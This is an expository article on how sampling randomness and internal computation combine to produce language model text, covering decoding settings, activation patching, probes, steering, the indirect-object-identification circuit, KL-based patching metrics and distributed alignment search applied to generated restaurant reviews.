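# Interpreting Sampled Text: What Comes from a Language Model's Computation and What from Chance

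## How a language model produces text from computation and chance

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To generate text, the software around the network picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The pick usually involves a random number, so the same model with the same prompt can write a positive restaurant review on one run and a negative one on the next.

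Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, would like to explain the difference, but there may be little inside the network that explains it. The Pr(Ai)2R Group's *Evaluating and Understanding Generative LLMs*, an unpublished account of a project on generated restaurant reviews, describes a worst case in which positive and negative reviews are equally likely and the random drawing of tokens alone determines which kind is produced. It closes with the question of how much of a text comes from internal computation and how much from the "luck of the draw". Making that question precise requires knowing exactly where chance enters.

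### From prefix to token

Each step starts from the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens the model has produced so far. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation that follows. The network replaces each token with a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, feed-forward blocks transform each position separately, and the network adds the results to the existing vectors. These intermediate vectors are called activations. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the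 sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

Nothing is random up to this point. The same prefix and weights (the network's numbers, fixed by training) give the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences between reruns, which a later section covers.

Suppose now that a prompt asks for a restaurant review and only two first tokens have any probability: "The" with 0.7 and "Sadly" with 0.3. The numbers are invented and will serve throughout. Before drawing, the software often reshapes such probabilities. One setting, the temperature t, divides every logit before the softmax:

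p(v) = exp(z(v)/t) / Σ exp(z(w)/t)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. If the probabilities at t = 1 are 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of "The" rises to 0.84 at t = 0.5 and falls to 0.60 at t = 2.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, removes less likely tokens altogether. The software ranks tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, sets the other probabilities to zero and rescales those that remain. Both "The" and "Sadly" are possible openings with p = 0.9, but only "The" is possible with p = 0.6. Top-k sampling is a cruder method that keeps a fixed number k of the most likely tokens.

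Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced top-p to fix problems they found when generating text with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model. Beam search, which looks for a continuation with high overall probability, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attributed the gibberish to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together likely enough to be sampled often. GPT-2 is obsolete, but Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, still describe top-k and top-p as common practice. Anyone who reports how often a model writes positive reviews therefore has to report the sampling settings too, since a different temperature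 or cut-off can change the figure.

The simplest sampler then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and picks "The" if u is below 0.7 and "Sadly" otherwise. The software appends the chosen token to the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the sampler draws a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. If the sampler picks "Sadly", the network's next input includes that word but doesn't mark it as the less likely option. The word therefore affects every later probability exactly as it would have if it had been the only possible opening.

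In greedy decoding, the software takes the token with the highest probability at each step instead of drawing one at random. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) groups it with beam search as deterministic, separate from the methods that sample. In the example, greedy decoding always starts with "The" and produces the same review, so the result is either always positive or never positive. This is convenient for experiments, but it doesn't show the range of text that sampling would produce. The 3 runs in 10 that would have opened with "Sadly" never occur, so experimenters don't see what the network computes after that word.

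### The text as a function

Chatzi and colleagues write the whole loop as a causal model. In slightly simplified notation, with the temperature and cut-off counted as part of the sampler, one step is:

- probabilities = network(prefix, weights)
- token = sampler(probabilities, noise for this step)
- new prefix = prefix + token

Chaining the steps together gives two functions:

- text = F(prompt, weights, noise)
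- outcome = g(text)

The noise is the full set of random numbers the sampler uses across all steps. F contains no other randomness. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes that, in its own version of this model, the text is deterministic once the noise variables have their values. In practice, a pseudo-random number generator supplies the numbers, and storing its state makes it possible to produce them again. They still count as chance because they are independent of the prompt and hold no information about restaurants, service or food.

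The function g represents whatever assigns the outcome, such as a human reader or a classifier that labels a review positive or negative. It maps a vast number of texts to a few labels, so many draws change the wording but not the outcome. For example, g gives a review the same label whether the reviewer calls the soup "tasty" or "delicious".

The review turns out positive with probability 0.8 after "The" and 0.1 after "Sadly". Each probability averages over all the later draws in its branch. The overall probability of a positive review is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

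| Opening | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| "Sadly" | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Either | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The opening is a strong hint about the outcome but does not determine it. About a third of the negative reviews (0.14 out of 0.41) start with "The".

### Three questions about one review

A person who asks why a model wrote a negative review could be asking any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

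The model's outcome distribution depends only on its computation, so computation alone explains why this prompt leads to positive reviews with probability 0.59 and not 0.9. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The sum of these products over all the texts that g labels positive is 0.59. This sum includes no random numbers, so it is the same for two people who run the model with different noise.

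Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so researchers estimate the outcome distribution by sampling continuations and counting how many have each outcome. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, did this early on with GPT-2 and an older type of network. One of their prompts was "Even though the band left the party", where the party may be the thing the band left or the subject of the next clause ("the party went on for another hour"). They sampled 100 completions per prompt and used a parser to sort them by interpretation. For 20 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 produced the "party went on" interpretation in about 3% of completions on average. Adding a comma after "left" raised the share to nearly 100%, which shows that something in the prompt controls the outcome distribution.

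Estimates in such a study have some error because they come from a limited number of random draws. With 100 sampled reviews, an estimate of 0.59 has a standard error of about 0.05, and reducing that to 0.005 takes 10,000 reviews. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change how the model's probability is split between positive and negative reviews.

The prompt and weights alone don't explain why this particular text came out as it did, since they also yield positive reviews. The explanation has to include the draws. In this case, u landed above 0.7, "Sadly" went into the prefix, and the later draws stayed off the few paths that lead back to a positive review. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) describe the problem this causes for methods that score how much each input word contributed to the next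 token. These methods take the sampled token as given, so a different random seed may change both the token and its entire explanation. They suggest explaining the probabilities across the vocabulary instead, which is sensible, though it explains the distribution rather than this particular text.

*What would change if someone altered a component of the network?* Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "Sadly" from 0.3 to 0.2, raises that of "The" to 0.8, and leaves the chance of a positive review after each opening unchanged. The probability of a positive review becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. This calculation, too, uses only the probabilities. The effect on a particular existing review is harder to determine because it also depends on the sampler and the value of u. With the simple sampler above, the edit moves the border between the two openings from 0.7 to 0.8. A review that began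 with "Sadly" because u was 0.75 would now begin with "The", while a review with u at 0.9 would still begin with "Sadly".

Ravfogel and colleagues draw this distinction with terms from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention changes the system and yields new, unrelated samples from it, while a counterfactual is what a given sample would have been had the system been different. Knowing the probabilities is enough for interventions, but counterfactuals also require specifying how the sampler turns noise into tokens, because two samplers with identical probabilities can produce different counterfactual versions of the same text. Chatzi and colleagues reach the same conclusion, so they fix a sampler and reuse the same random draws after the change. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does the same for student writing, and a later section examines this approach.

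### Why "model or luck" is not a clean choice

The probabilities in this example don't determine what percentage of the negative review is due to the model and what percentage is due to luck. The draw of "Sadly" was bad luck in the sense that it had a 3-in-10 chance, but the network's computation set that chance. The same computation made the draw matter by giving negative continuations a probability of 0.9 once "Sadly" was in the text. Explaining the review therefore requires both the draw and the computed probabilities, and dividing the credit between them would require an additional rule.

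Even the worst case that worried the Pr(Ai)2R Group leaves researchers something to study. Suppose a model writes positive and negative reviews equally often, and the first word determines which kind it writes. Chance selects that word, but everything that makes the rest of the review agree with it is computation, which a researcher can study.

The overall probability of a positive review also doesn't show how the outcome depends on each draw. A second model could have a 0.59 probability of writing a positive review whether its first word is "The" or "Sadly". Given only the prompt, both models have the same probability of a positive review, but the second model's first word affects only style, and the sentiment is settled later. In the first model, drawing "Sadly" lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.59 to 0.1. We can therefore measure how much a particular draw changed the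 probability, even though there is no good answer to how much of the outcome was luck.

### Three tools: patching, probes and steering

Three techniques for looking into a network, or reaching into it, come up repeatedly in attempts to explain sampled text.

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run to see what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and stores the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart, and checks how far the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" have moved. Repeating this across layers shows where the landmark matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026),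 in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, define the effect as the change in a single output number, such as a logit, when the activation is replaced. A large effect means that the activation carries information about how the two prompts differ. The method does not detect parts of the network that treat both prompts alike, such as those that register that the sentence is about a place.

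A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from a network's activations, without changing the network itself. The researcher collects activations from many runs, labels each run (say, positive or negative) and tests whether the probe can predict the label on runs it has not seen. Success shows that the information can be recovered from the activations. Zhang and colleagues warn that it does not show that the model uses the information, so a probe result usually needs a follow-up intervention such as patching.

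Steering adds a vector to the activations during generation to push the text towards some property. In the survey's notation, the activation z becomes z + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over prompts that bring out the property and subtract the average over prompts that bring out its opposite. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative sentiment, uses patching to find the layer with the largest causal effect and takes the steering vector from that layer. The sampler still draws from the shifted probabilities, so a model steered towards praise can produce a complaint, and one cheerful review after steering is weak evidence that the vector had an effect.

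## Explaining one next token, and why the method does not carry over to sampled text

Activation patching requires a number that the researcher can measure while swapping activations. When the answer is a single next token, the researcher can use the logits. The best-known study of this kind, from 2022, examined GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It shows that patching can reveal a lot, but that this depends heavily on choosing a suitable task.

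### The indirect object identification study

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They built the sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects, each one token long.

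Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Softmax divides every token's exp(z) by the same sum, so the sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

z(Mary) − z(John) = log [ p(Mary) / p(John) ]

Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. But its mean probability was only 49%, so sampling from the unaltered probabilities would produce it about half the time. Most of the remaining probability presumably belongs to tokens that are neither name, and the logit difference leaves those out. That is reasonable for studying how the model tells Mary from John, but it means the logit difference doesn't describe the text people would get by sampling.

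To find the responsible components, Wang and colleagues paired every sentence with a copy containing three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The copy has the same grammar but no single right answer. They ran the original sentence, replaced one attention head's output with its output on the copy, and measured how far the logit difference fell. In their variant, path patching, the replaced output affects the network only along chosen paths. This separates a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads.

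They worked backwards from the logits to reconstruct a mechanism. Duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the name mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name instead and copy it to the output. These three types of head, along with four others that support or oppose them, form a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components that performs a task. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

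As a test, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. The account still had gaps. Removing all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads then did the copying. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. After some of these removals, the logit differences of the two were as much as 3.09 apart, which is nearly as large as the original logit difference.

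Later work gives more reason for caution about circuits, even when no token is sampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled datasets and with different settings, and found that small changes produced very different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can solve one task through several mechanisms, which standard methods merge into a single circuit.

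### Single-token tasks are still the usual choice

Sun (2025) wrote in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that "almost all of the mechanistic interpretability literature" deals with tasks that need only a single output token. Much of the work from 2026 also uses such tasks. Méloux and colleagues used three: a task about singular and plural verbs, one in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, and IOI. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also used IOI, in GPT-2 small, partly because a one-token answer is easy to score. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a trigger phrase that switches a model's output from English to French, and measured the switch in next-token logits even though language is a property of a whole text. This works because the first French word usually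 identifies the language. It would not work as well for the verdict of a review, which the first word seldom settles.

Some patching studies look at longer text. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches one component and then has the model write up to 4,096 tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) examines the text that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B generates after a patch. A handful of papers is too few to show how common each approach is, but they suggest that single-token tasks are still the norm, though no longer the only option.

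Restricting the output to one token isn't enough to make the method work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) warns that circuit discovery may mark the entire model as important when applied to next-token prediction in general rather than to a narrow task. IOI avoids this because its paired sentences differ in one controlled respect.

### What breaks with sampled text

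A two-token version of the restaurant reviews illustrates the difficulty. Each review consists of an opening ("The" or "Sadly") and a verdict ("good" or "bad"), and the positive rate is still 0.59. We can compare two edits to the network. An "opening edit" changes the probabilities of "The" and "Sadly" from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6. A "continuation edit" leaves those probabilities unchanged and lowers the probability of "good" after "The" from 0.8 to 0.5.

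| | Original | Opening edit | Continuation edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "The" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Positive after "The" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Positive after "Sadly" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Positive overall | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Logit of "The" minus logit of "Sadly" | 0.85 | −0.41 | 0.85 |

Both edits bring the positive rate to 0.38, but only the opening edit changes the first token's logits. A researcher who patched every component and measured those logits would find the components responsible for the opening edit's effect and conclude that those responsible for the continuation edit's effect do nothing.

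Looking at a later token doesn't solve this, because real reviews don't give their verdict at a fixed position or choose it from a fixed pair of words. One reviewer calls the soup "cold", another says it is "not worth the price", and a third writes "we won't be back". Adding up the probabilities of all negative words at some position would miss the last two and would wrongly count "cold" when it describes the beer.

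**The draw has no useful gradient.** Researchers rarely patch every component one by one in a large model, because exact patching takes a separate run for each component and each example. They often use an approximation instead, which Sun describes in the following form (here in simplified notation):

effect ≈ (replacement activation − original activation) · gradient of the metric

The gradient measures how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass per example give the estimate for all components. This works for a logit difference but not for a sampled word. With u at 0.5, the simple sampler picks "The" whether its probability is 0.70 or 0.71. The output stays "The" until that probability falls to 0.5, then jumps to "Sadly", so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist.

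The positive rate, in contrast, does change smoothly. If g, the function that labels finished texts, is 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones, then

gradient of the positive rate = average over sampled texts of [ g(text) × gradient of log P(text) ]

This follows from differentiating the sum of P(text) × g(text) over all texts. In the example, the positive rate rises by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per unit increase in the probability of "The", and the formula gives the same value. But the formula requires an average over many texts, and with few samples the average is noisy.

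**A patch can change the model's later input.** An IOI run ends with one set of logits, so a patch never alters the model's own input. If a patch turns "The" into "Sadly" in a sampled review, the new word enters the prefix. Every later activation can then differ from the original run because of the patch itself or the changed text, and a difference at the twentieth token doesn't show which caused it.

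The researcher also has to decide whether to keep patching while the model writes. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* patches only while the model processes the prompt, because copying the stored prompt activations onto every new token would contaminate the rest of the text. This is sensible, but it limits the experiment to information the model computes while processing the prompt, so the experiment would miss a component that starts to matter at the fifteenth word of the answer.

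A patch may also change the kind of text the model writes. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails* sorts what Llama writes after a patch into seven types, ranging from full reasoning to a bare final answer. After patches at numeric tokens, between 69% and 81% of the outputs contained only a final answer. Patches at operators such as plus signs produced a bare equation in 42.5% of cases. A score that records only whether the answer is right would not distinguish changes in content from changes in form.

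**Positions don't line up.** The sixth token plays the same role in two IOI sentences from the same template, but in two reviews it might be "waiter" in one and "but" in the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, patches between completions of unequal length by cutting the longer one to match the shorter and copying activations position by position. This can swap activations that have nothing to do with each other. A later section covers methods that contrast whole responses.

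Even with perfect alignment, the deciding point can differ between samples. One review turns negative at "Sadly", while another starts politely and turns at a "but" in its third sentence. If different attention heads cause the two turns, averaging their effects at a fixed position will make both look weak.

**Sampling adds computation and error.** One could measure the positive rate after each patch instead of the logits. For GPT-2 small, sampling 100 reviews for each of its 144 heads means generating 14,400 reviews for a single prompt. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between a patched and an unpatched rate has a standard error of about 0.07. An effect as large as the drop from 0.59 to 0.38 would be detectable, but a change of 0.03 would not. In an IOI run, by contrast, a patch's effect on the logits of one sentence has no sampling error.

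### Greedy decoding and fixed texts

Greedy decoding always takes the token v with the largest z(v) instead of drawing one at random. Each patch therefore produces one text, which can be compared with the unpatched text without repeated sampling. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* combines patching with greedy decoding, and the computation still took between a few hours and about a day per model on one graphics processor.

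Greedy decoding does not show shifts in probability that leave the ranking of tokens unchanged. The original review model would greedily write "The" and "good" every time. Under the opening edit it would write "Sadly" and "bad", so the positive rate would appear to fall from 100% to zero. A milder continuation edit, from 0.8 to 0.6, would not change the greedy text, although it lowers the positive rate in sampled text from 0.59 to 0.45.

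Another approach is to sample a text once, hold it fixed and explain its probability. The usual target is the sequence log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the text's tokens:

log P(text | prompt) = Σ log p(token t | prompt, tokens before t)

This sum has a gradient, unlike the draw. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used it to ask whether the parts of a question that matter for a model's answer also matter for its explanation of that answer. They sampled five explanations per question at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. For each explanation, they computed an attribution, which scores how much each prompt token contributed. They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the scores for the answer.

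In their results, the same model and question can yield noticeably different attributions depending on which explanation the sampler happened to produce. On one set of questions, with Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlation was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. Picking the extremes of five guarantees some gap, and the attribution method, LIME, is noisy because it uses 500 random perturbations of the prompt. But a gradient-based method without random perturbations also gave a gap, from 0.34 to 0.49. The formula uses the unaltered probabilities, so the score doesn't describe the reshaped distribution from which the explanations came.

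Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, evaluate attributions by deleting the parts of the input with the highest scores and measuring the drop in the log-probability of the same fixed text:

drop = log P(text | full input) − log P(text | input with those parts removed)

This suits their purpose, which includes finding the passages that support a particular response. It is less well suited to explaining sentiment, because it measures the probability of one exact wording, not of all the texts that share its meaning. Suppose removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of "tasty" from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises that of "delicious" by the same amount. The log-probability of a fixed review containing "tasty" drops by log 9, or about 2.2, but a newly sampled review is as likely to be positive as before.

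Analyzing a fixed text also doesn't show what happens on branches the text didn't take. The two-token review "Sadly", "bad" has probability 0.27 before and after the continuation edit, so its log-probability doesn't change, even though the edit turned a large share of the other reviews negative. Researchers can choose a text from the other branch or write one themselves. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) present *Inseq*, a toolkit that can force a model through any chosen text and compute attributions along the way, but they caution that this has limits when the text is far from what the model would naturally produce.

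### Averaging over the tokens

Sarti and colleagues also explain why attribution gets harder once a model generates more than one token. A classifier gives one list of scores, one per input token. A generator gives a matrix, with a score for every input token at every output token, and each generated token becomes an input for the next. To reduce the matrix to one list for the prompt, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, average over the output:

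score of prompt token i = (1/T) × Σ (score of prompt token i for output token t)

The sum runs over all T output tokens, up to 100 in their examples. They generate the text greedily and keep only the scores of prompt tokens, discarding those of tokens the model has already written.

The average gives every output token the same weight. Suppose one word in the prompt has a score of 1 for "Sadly" and 0 for the 99 tokens after it, for an average of 0.01. Another word has a score of 0.1 for each of 50 filler tokens and 0 for the other 50, for an average of 0.05. The second word looks five times as important, although the first may have decided the sentiment. Discarding the scores assigned to generated tokens makes this worse. If the rest of the review is negative because "Sadly" is already in the text, the scores for that negativity go to "Sadly" and are discarded because it isn't in the prompt.

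### Next-token and joint-token patching

Sun proposed two metrics for patching when the output has several tokens. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the model's original distribution P and its distribution Q after a patch,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The result is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Joint-token patching applies this formula to whole outputs. For two tokens, a and b, the chain rule of probability turns P(a, b) into P(a) P(b | a), and likewise for Q. The logarithm of the product becomes a sum:

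KL(joint) = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a) / Q(a) ] + Σ P(a, b) log [ P(b | a) / Q(b | a) ]

In the first sum, b no longer appears inside the logarithm. Adding up P(a, b) over all values of b leaves P(a), so this part is simply the KL divergence for the first token. In the second sum, P(a, b) is P(a) times P(b | a), which gives the KL divergence for the second token, averaged over the possible first tokens:

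KL(joint) = KL(first token) + average over a drawn from P of KL(second token given a)

Repeating the step extends the result to text of any length. The joint divergence is the sum of one term per position, and each term is an average over prefixes sampled from the original model.

Next-token patching keeps the sum but, at each position, uses a single prefix from the expected answer instead of averaging over prefixes. It is therefore exact and takes little compute, and it suits the addition problems on which Sun used it with Google's Gemma 2 2B, because each has one correct result. A review has no expected answer, so someone has to choose a reference text, and that choice can determine the result. For the continuation edit, next-token patching gives 0.19 if the reference review starts with "The" and exactly 0 if it starts with "Sadly". The joint divergence weights the two cases by how often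 they occur, which gives 0.7 × 0.19 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.13. The opening edit is 0.18 under both metrics.

The joint divergence is infeasible to compute exactly for long texts, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion two-token openings, but the derivation suggests a way to estimate it. One can sample texts from the original model, run both the original and the patched model over each text, add up the divergences at every position and average the totals. Because the samples come only from the original model, the metric is not very sensitive to new behaviour. If a patch moves 5% of the reviews to an opening that the original model never used and keeps the others in the same proportions, the divergence is only about 0.05.

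For open-ended output without a correct answer, Sun also proposed comparing the model's response with a blank, in which padding tokens replace the response. Patching activations from the blank run into the run with the response shows which components are necessary to recover that response. For a negative review, this method compares the review with no review at all, so a component that helps the model write fluent English can score as highly as one that makes the review negative.

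The joint divergence has a similar weakness, because it measures every change in wording. For example, an edit might swap the probabilities of "tasty" and "delicious", from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, in a position that every review passes through. This edit has no effect on sentiment, but its divergence is 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76, nearly ten times that of the opening edit. If the researcher sorts the texts into positive and negative before comparing the distributions, the synonym swap has a divergence of 0, and the opening and continuation edits both have 0.09. But no single run of the network provides the probabilities of positive and negative reviews, so the researcher has to estimate them by sampling reviews with and without each edit.

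## Restaurant reviews: locating the source of a generated sentiment

In the Pr(Ai)2R Group's restaurant-review project, Amir Zur tried to apply activation patching to free text to find which part of a model determines whether a review it writes praises or criticizes the service. Swapping the component he found produced the intended sentiment 40% of the time, in a model he describes as consistent about 60% of the time. Whether 40% is a good result depends on how strongly the prompt alone determines the sentiment, and on how often the intended sentiment would appear after a swap that had no effect on it.

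### Edited reviews as target outputs

Zur first planned to work with short stories. He asked ChatGPT for stories that differed only in the main character's trait, such as "strong" or "fast", but it was hard to check that everything else stayed the same, and he gave up on the dataset.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a collection of restaurant reviews, by paying crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 OpenTable reviews so that one aspect changed and the rest stayed the same. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise. Each can be positive, negative or "unknown", meaning that the review expresses no view of it. In their toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The collection grew to 15,089 texts, and five workers labelled each one. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal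 of the edit. In 851 pairs, the aspect labels differ only on service, with one review positive and the other negative.

Earlier work such as *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) used CEBaB's reviews as inputs to sentiment classifiers. Zur instead used them as target outputs for a language model. He ran the model on a source prompt and swapped some of the resulting activations into a run on a base prompt about a different restaurant. If the swap transfers only the service sentiment, the base run should become more likely to produce the edited version of its own review. He did not expect the model to produce that exact text, because the same complaint about a waiter can be worded in many ways. CEBaB contains 176 cases in which the same original review and the same editing goal led to two different edits.

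### Tuning and probing the model

Zur used Phi-3 mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. He gave it an earlier review and asked it to express the same sentiments in a new review of another restaurant. He avoided direct instructions such as "be unhappy with the service" because they would show only where the model applies a decision, not where it makes one. To make the model repeat the earlier review's sentiments, he fine-tuned it on sampled reviews whose sentiments matched those of the review in the prompt.

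Zur then generated ten reviews for each held-out prompt. He trained a classifier on CEBaB, starting from the small pretrained language model RoBERTa, and used it to label the service sentiment of each review. Tuning made the ten reviews agree more often, but they were still well short of full agreement.

Next he trained linear probes to predict the service sentiment of the coming review from activations at different layers and token positions. Around the middle layers, the probes became able to predict it from the last token of the prompt. But the prompt already contains a review that gives an opinion of the service, and a probe that detects this opinion will predict correctly whenever the new review shares it. A harder test would use only prompts on which the model tends to depart from the earlier review's opinion.

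### How distributed alignment search works

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, so Zur turned to distributed alignment search (DAS). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. DAS learns a set of directions within an activation and replaces only those, whereas ordinary patching replaces a whole activation or a chosen set of neurons.

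A tiny network from their work shows why directions matter. It receives two truth values, x1 and x2, coded as 1 and 0, and should output "true" only if both are true:

- h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
- h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2
- output = "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8

The network gives the right output for every input. Suppose a researcher guesses that neuron h1 stores x1. To test this, she copies h1's value of 0.60 from a run on (true, true) into a run on (false, true), where h2 is 0.94. If her guess were right, the output would now be "true", but h1 + h2 is only 1.54, which is too low for "true". The network has rotated its two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. If she rotates the pair (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly x1. Copying that coordinate instead gives a sum of 1.88 and the output "true".

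In a large network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down a simple causal model with a named variable, here the service sentiment, and chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k.
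2. The network processes the source and base prompts, and the software stores both activations at the chosen place.
3. A rotation matrix R expresses both activations in new coordinates. The software replaces the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source activation and rotates the result back.
4. The network completes the base run from this new activation. A loss measures how far its output is from the one the causal model predicts.
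5. Gradient descent adjusts R over many pairs to reduce the loss. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base–source pairs for which the patched network gives the output that the causal model predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the causal model and in the network. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two tasks. On one, a puzzle about whether pairs of objects match, the best search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. Their networks solved both tasks perfectly and gave one label per input, so no sampling was involved.

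The output is a whole review, so Zur used the edited CEBaB review as the target and its negative sequence log-probability after the swap as the loss. The loss has one term per token, and most of the terms have little to do with service. In the lobster example, only the change from "but rude" to "and friendly" does. Abraham and colleagues found that edit distances, as a fraction of text length, clustered around 0.28 and 0.77, so many real edits changed much more than a phrase. Zur reports that the loss fell during training, but it could have fallen partly because the swap made unrelated words in these reviews more likely. The interchange accuracy is better evidence because he measured it by labelling the reviews that the patched model wrote.

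### What the 40% leaves open

The 40% figure covers positive and negative reviews and excludes those in which the service sentiment is "unknown". Zur doesn't explain whether he excluded only cases in which the *intended* sentiment was unknown or also those in which the *generated* review expressed none. His discussion also gives no chance baseline, which would depend heavily on which cases he excluded.

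If he dropped only the unknown targets and counted a generated "unknown" as a miss, 40% would be a small improvement over ignoring the swap. Of the CEBaB texts with a majority label for service, 34% are positive, 34% negative and 32% unknown, so a model that wrote reviews in these proportions and ignored the swap would match the intended sentiment about 34% of the time. If he also dropped the generated unknowns, a model that ignored the swap and wrote praise and complaints equally often would score 50%, and 40% would be below chance.

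The score also depends on the choice of pairs. Suppose there are only two sentiment labels, base and source always have opposite ones, and the model follows its prompt 60% of the time. A swap that does nothing would still score 40%, because 40% of the base reviews already have the sentiment the swap was meant to produce. Zur doesn't say whether his pairs had this form, but the example shows that his figure is hard to interpret without the same count for unpatched runs.

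Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, ran such baselines for an extended version of DAS. They asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, whether a price lay within a given range. At one location the interchange accuracy was 0.83, and it fell to 0.53 when they replaced the learned rotation with a random one. They also ran the search on a network with random weights, which could not do the task. Some of the alignments they found there reached 69%, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer (66%), but dropped to 0% in their robustness checks. A flexible search can evidently find directions that change the output even in a network that computes nothing useful. Zur tested his component on held-out examples, which offers some protection against this, but a random-rotation baseline would also have been useful.

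### Does the prompt settle the sentiment?

Zur also worried about the worst case described earlier, in which the draws alone determine the sentiment. The overall positive rate can't show whether this happens, because two different models could both write positive reviews half the time. A "divided" model always writes positive reviews on half of the prompts and never on the rest, while a "coin" model has a 0.5 probability of writing a positive review on every prompt.

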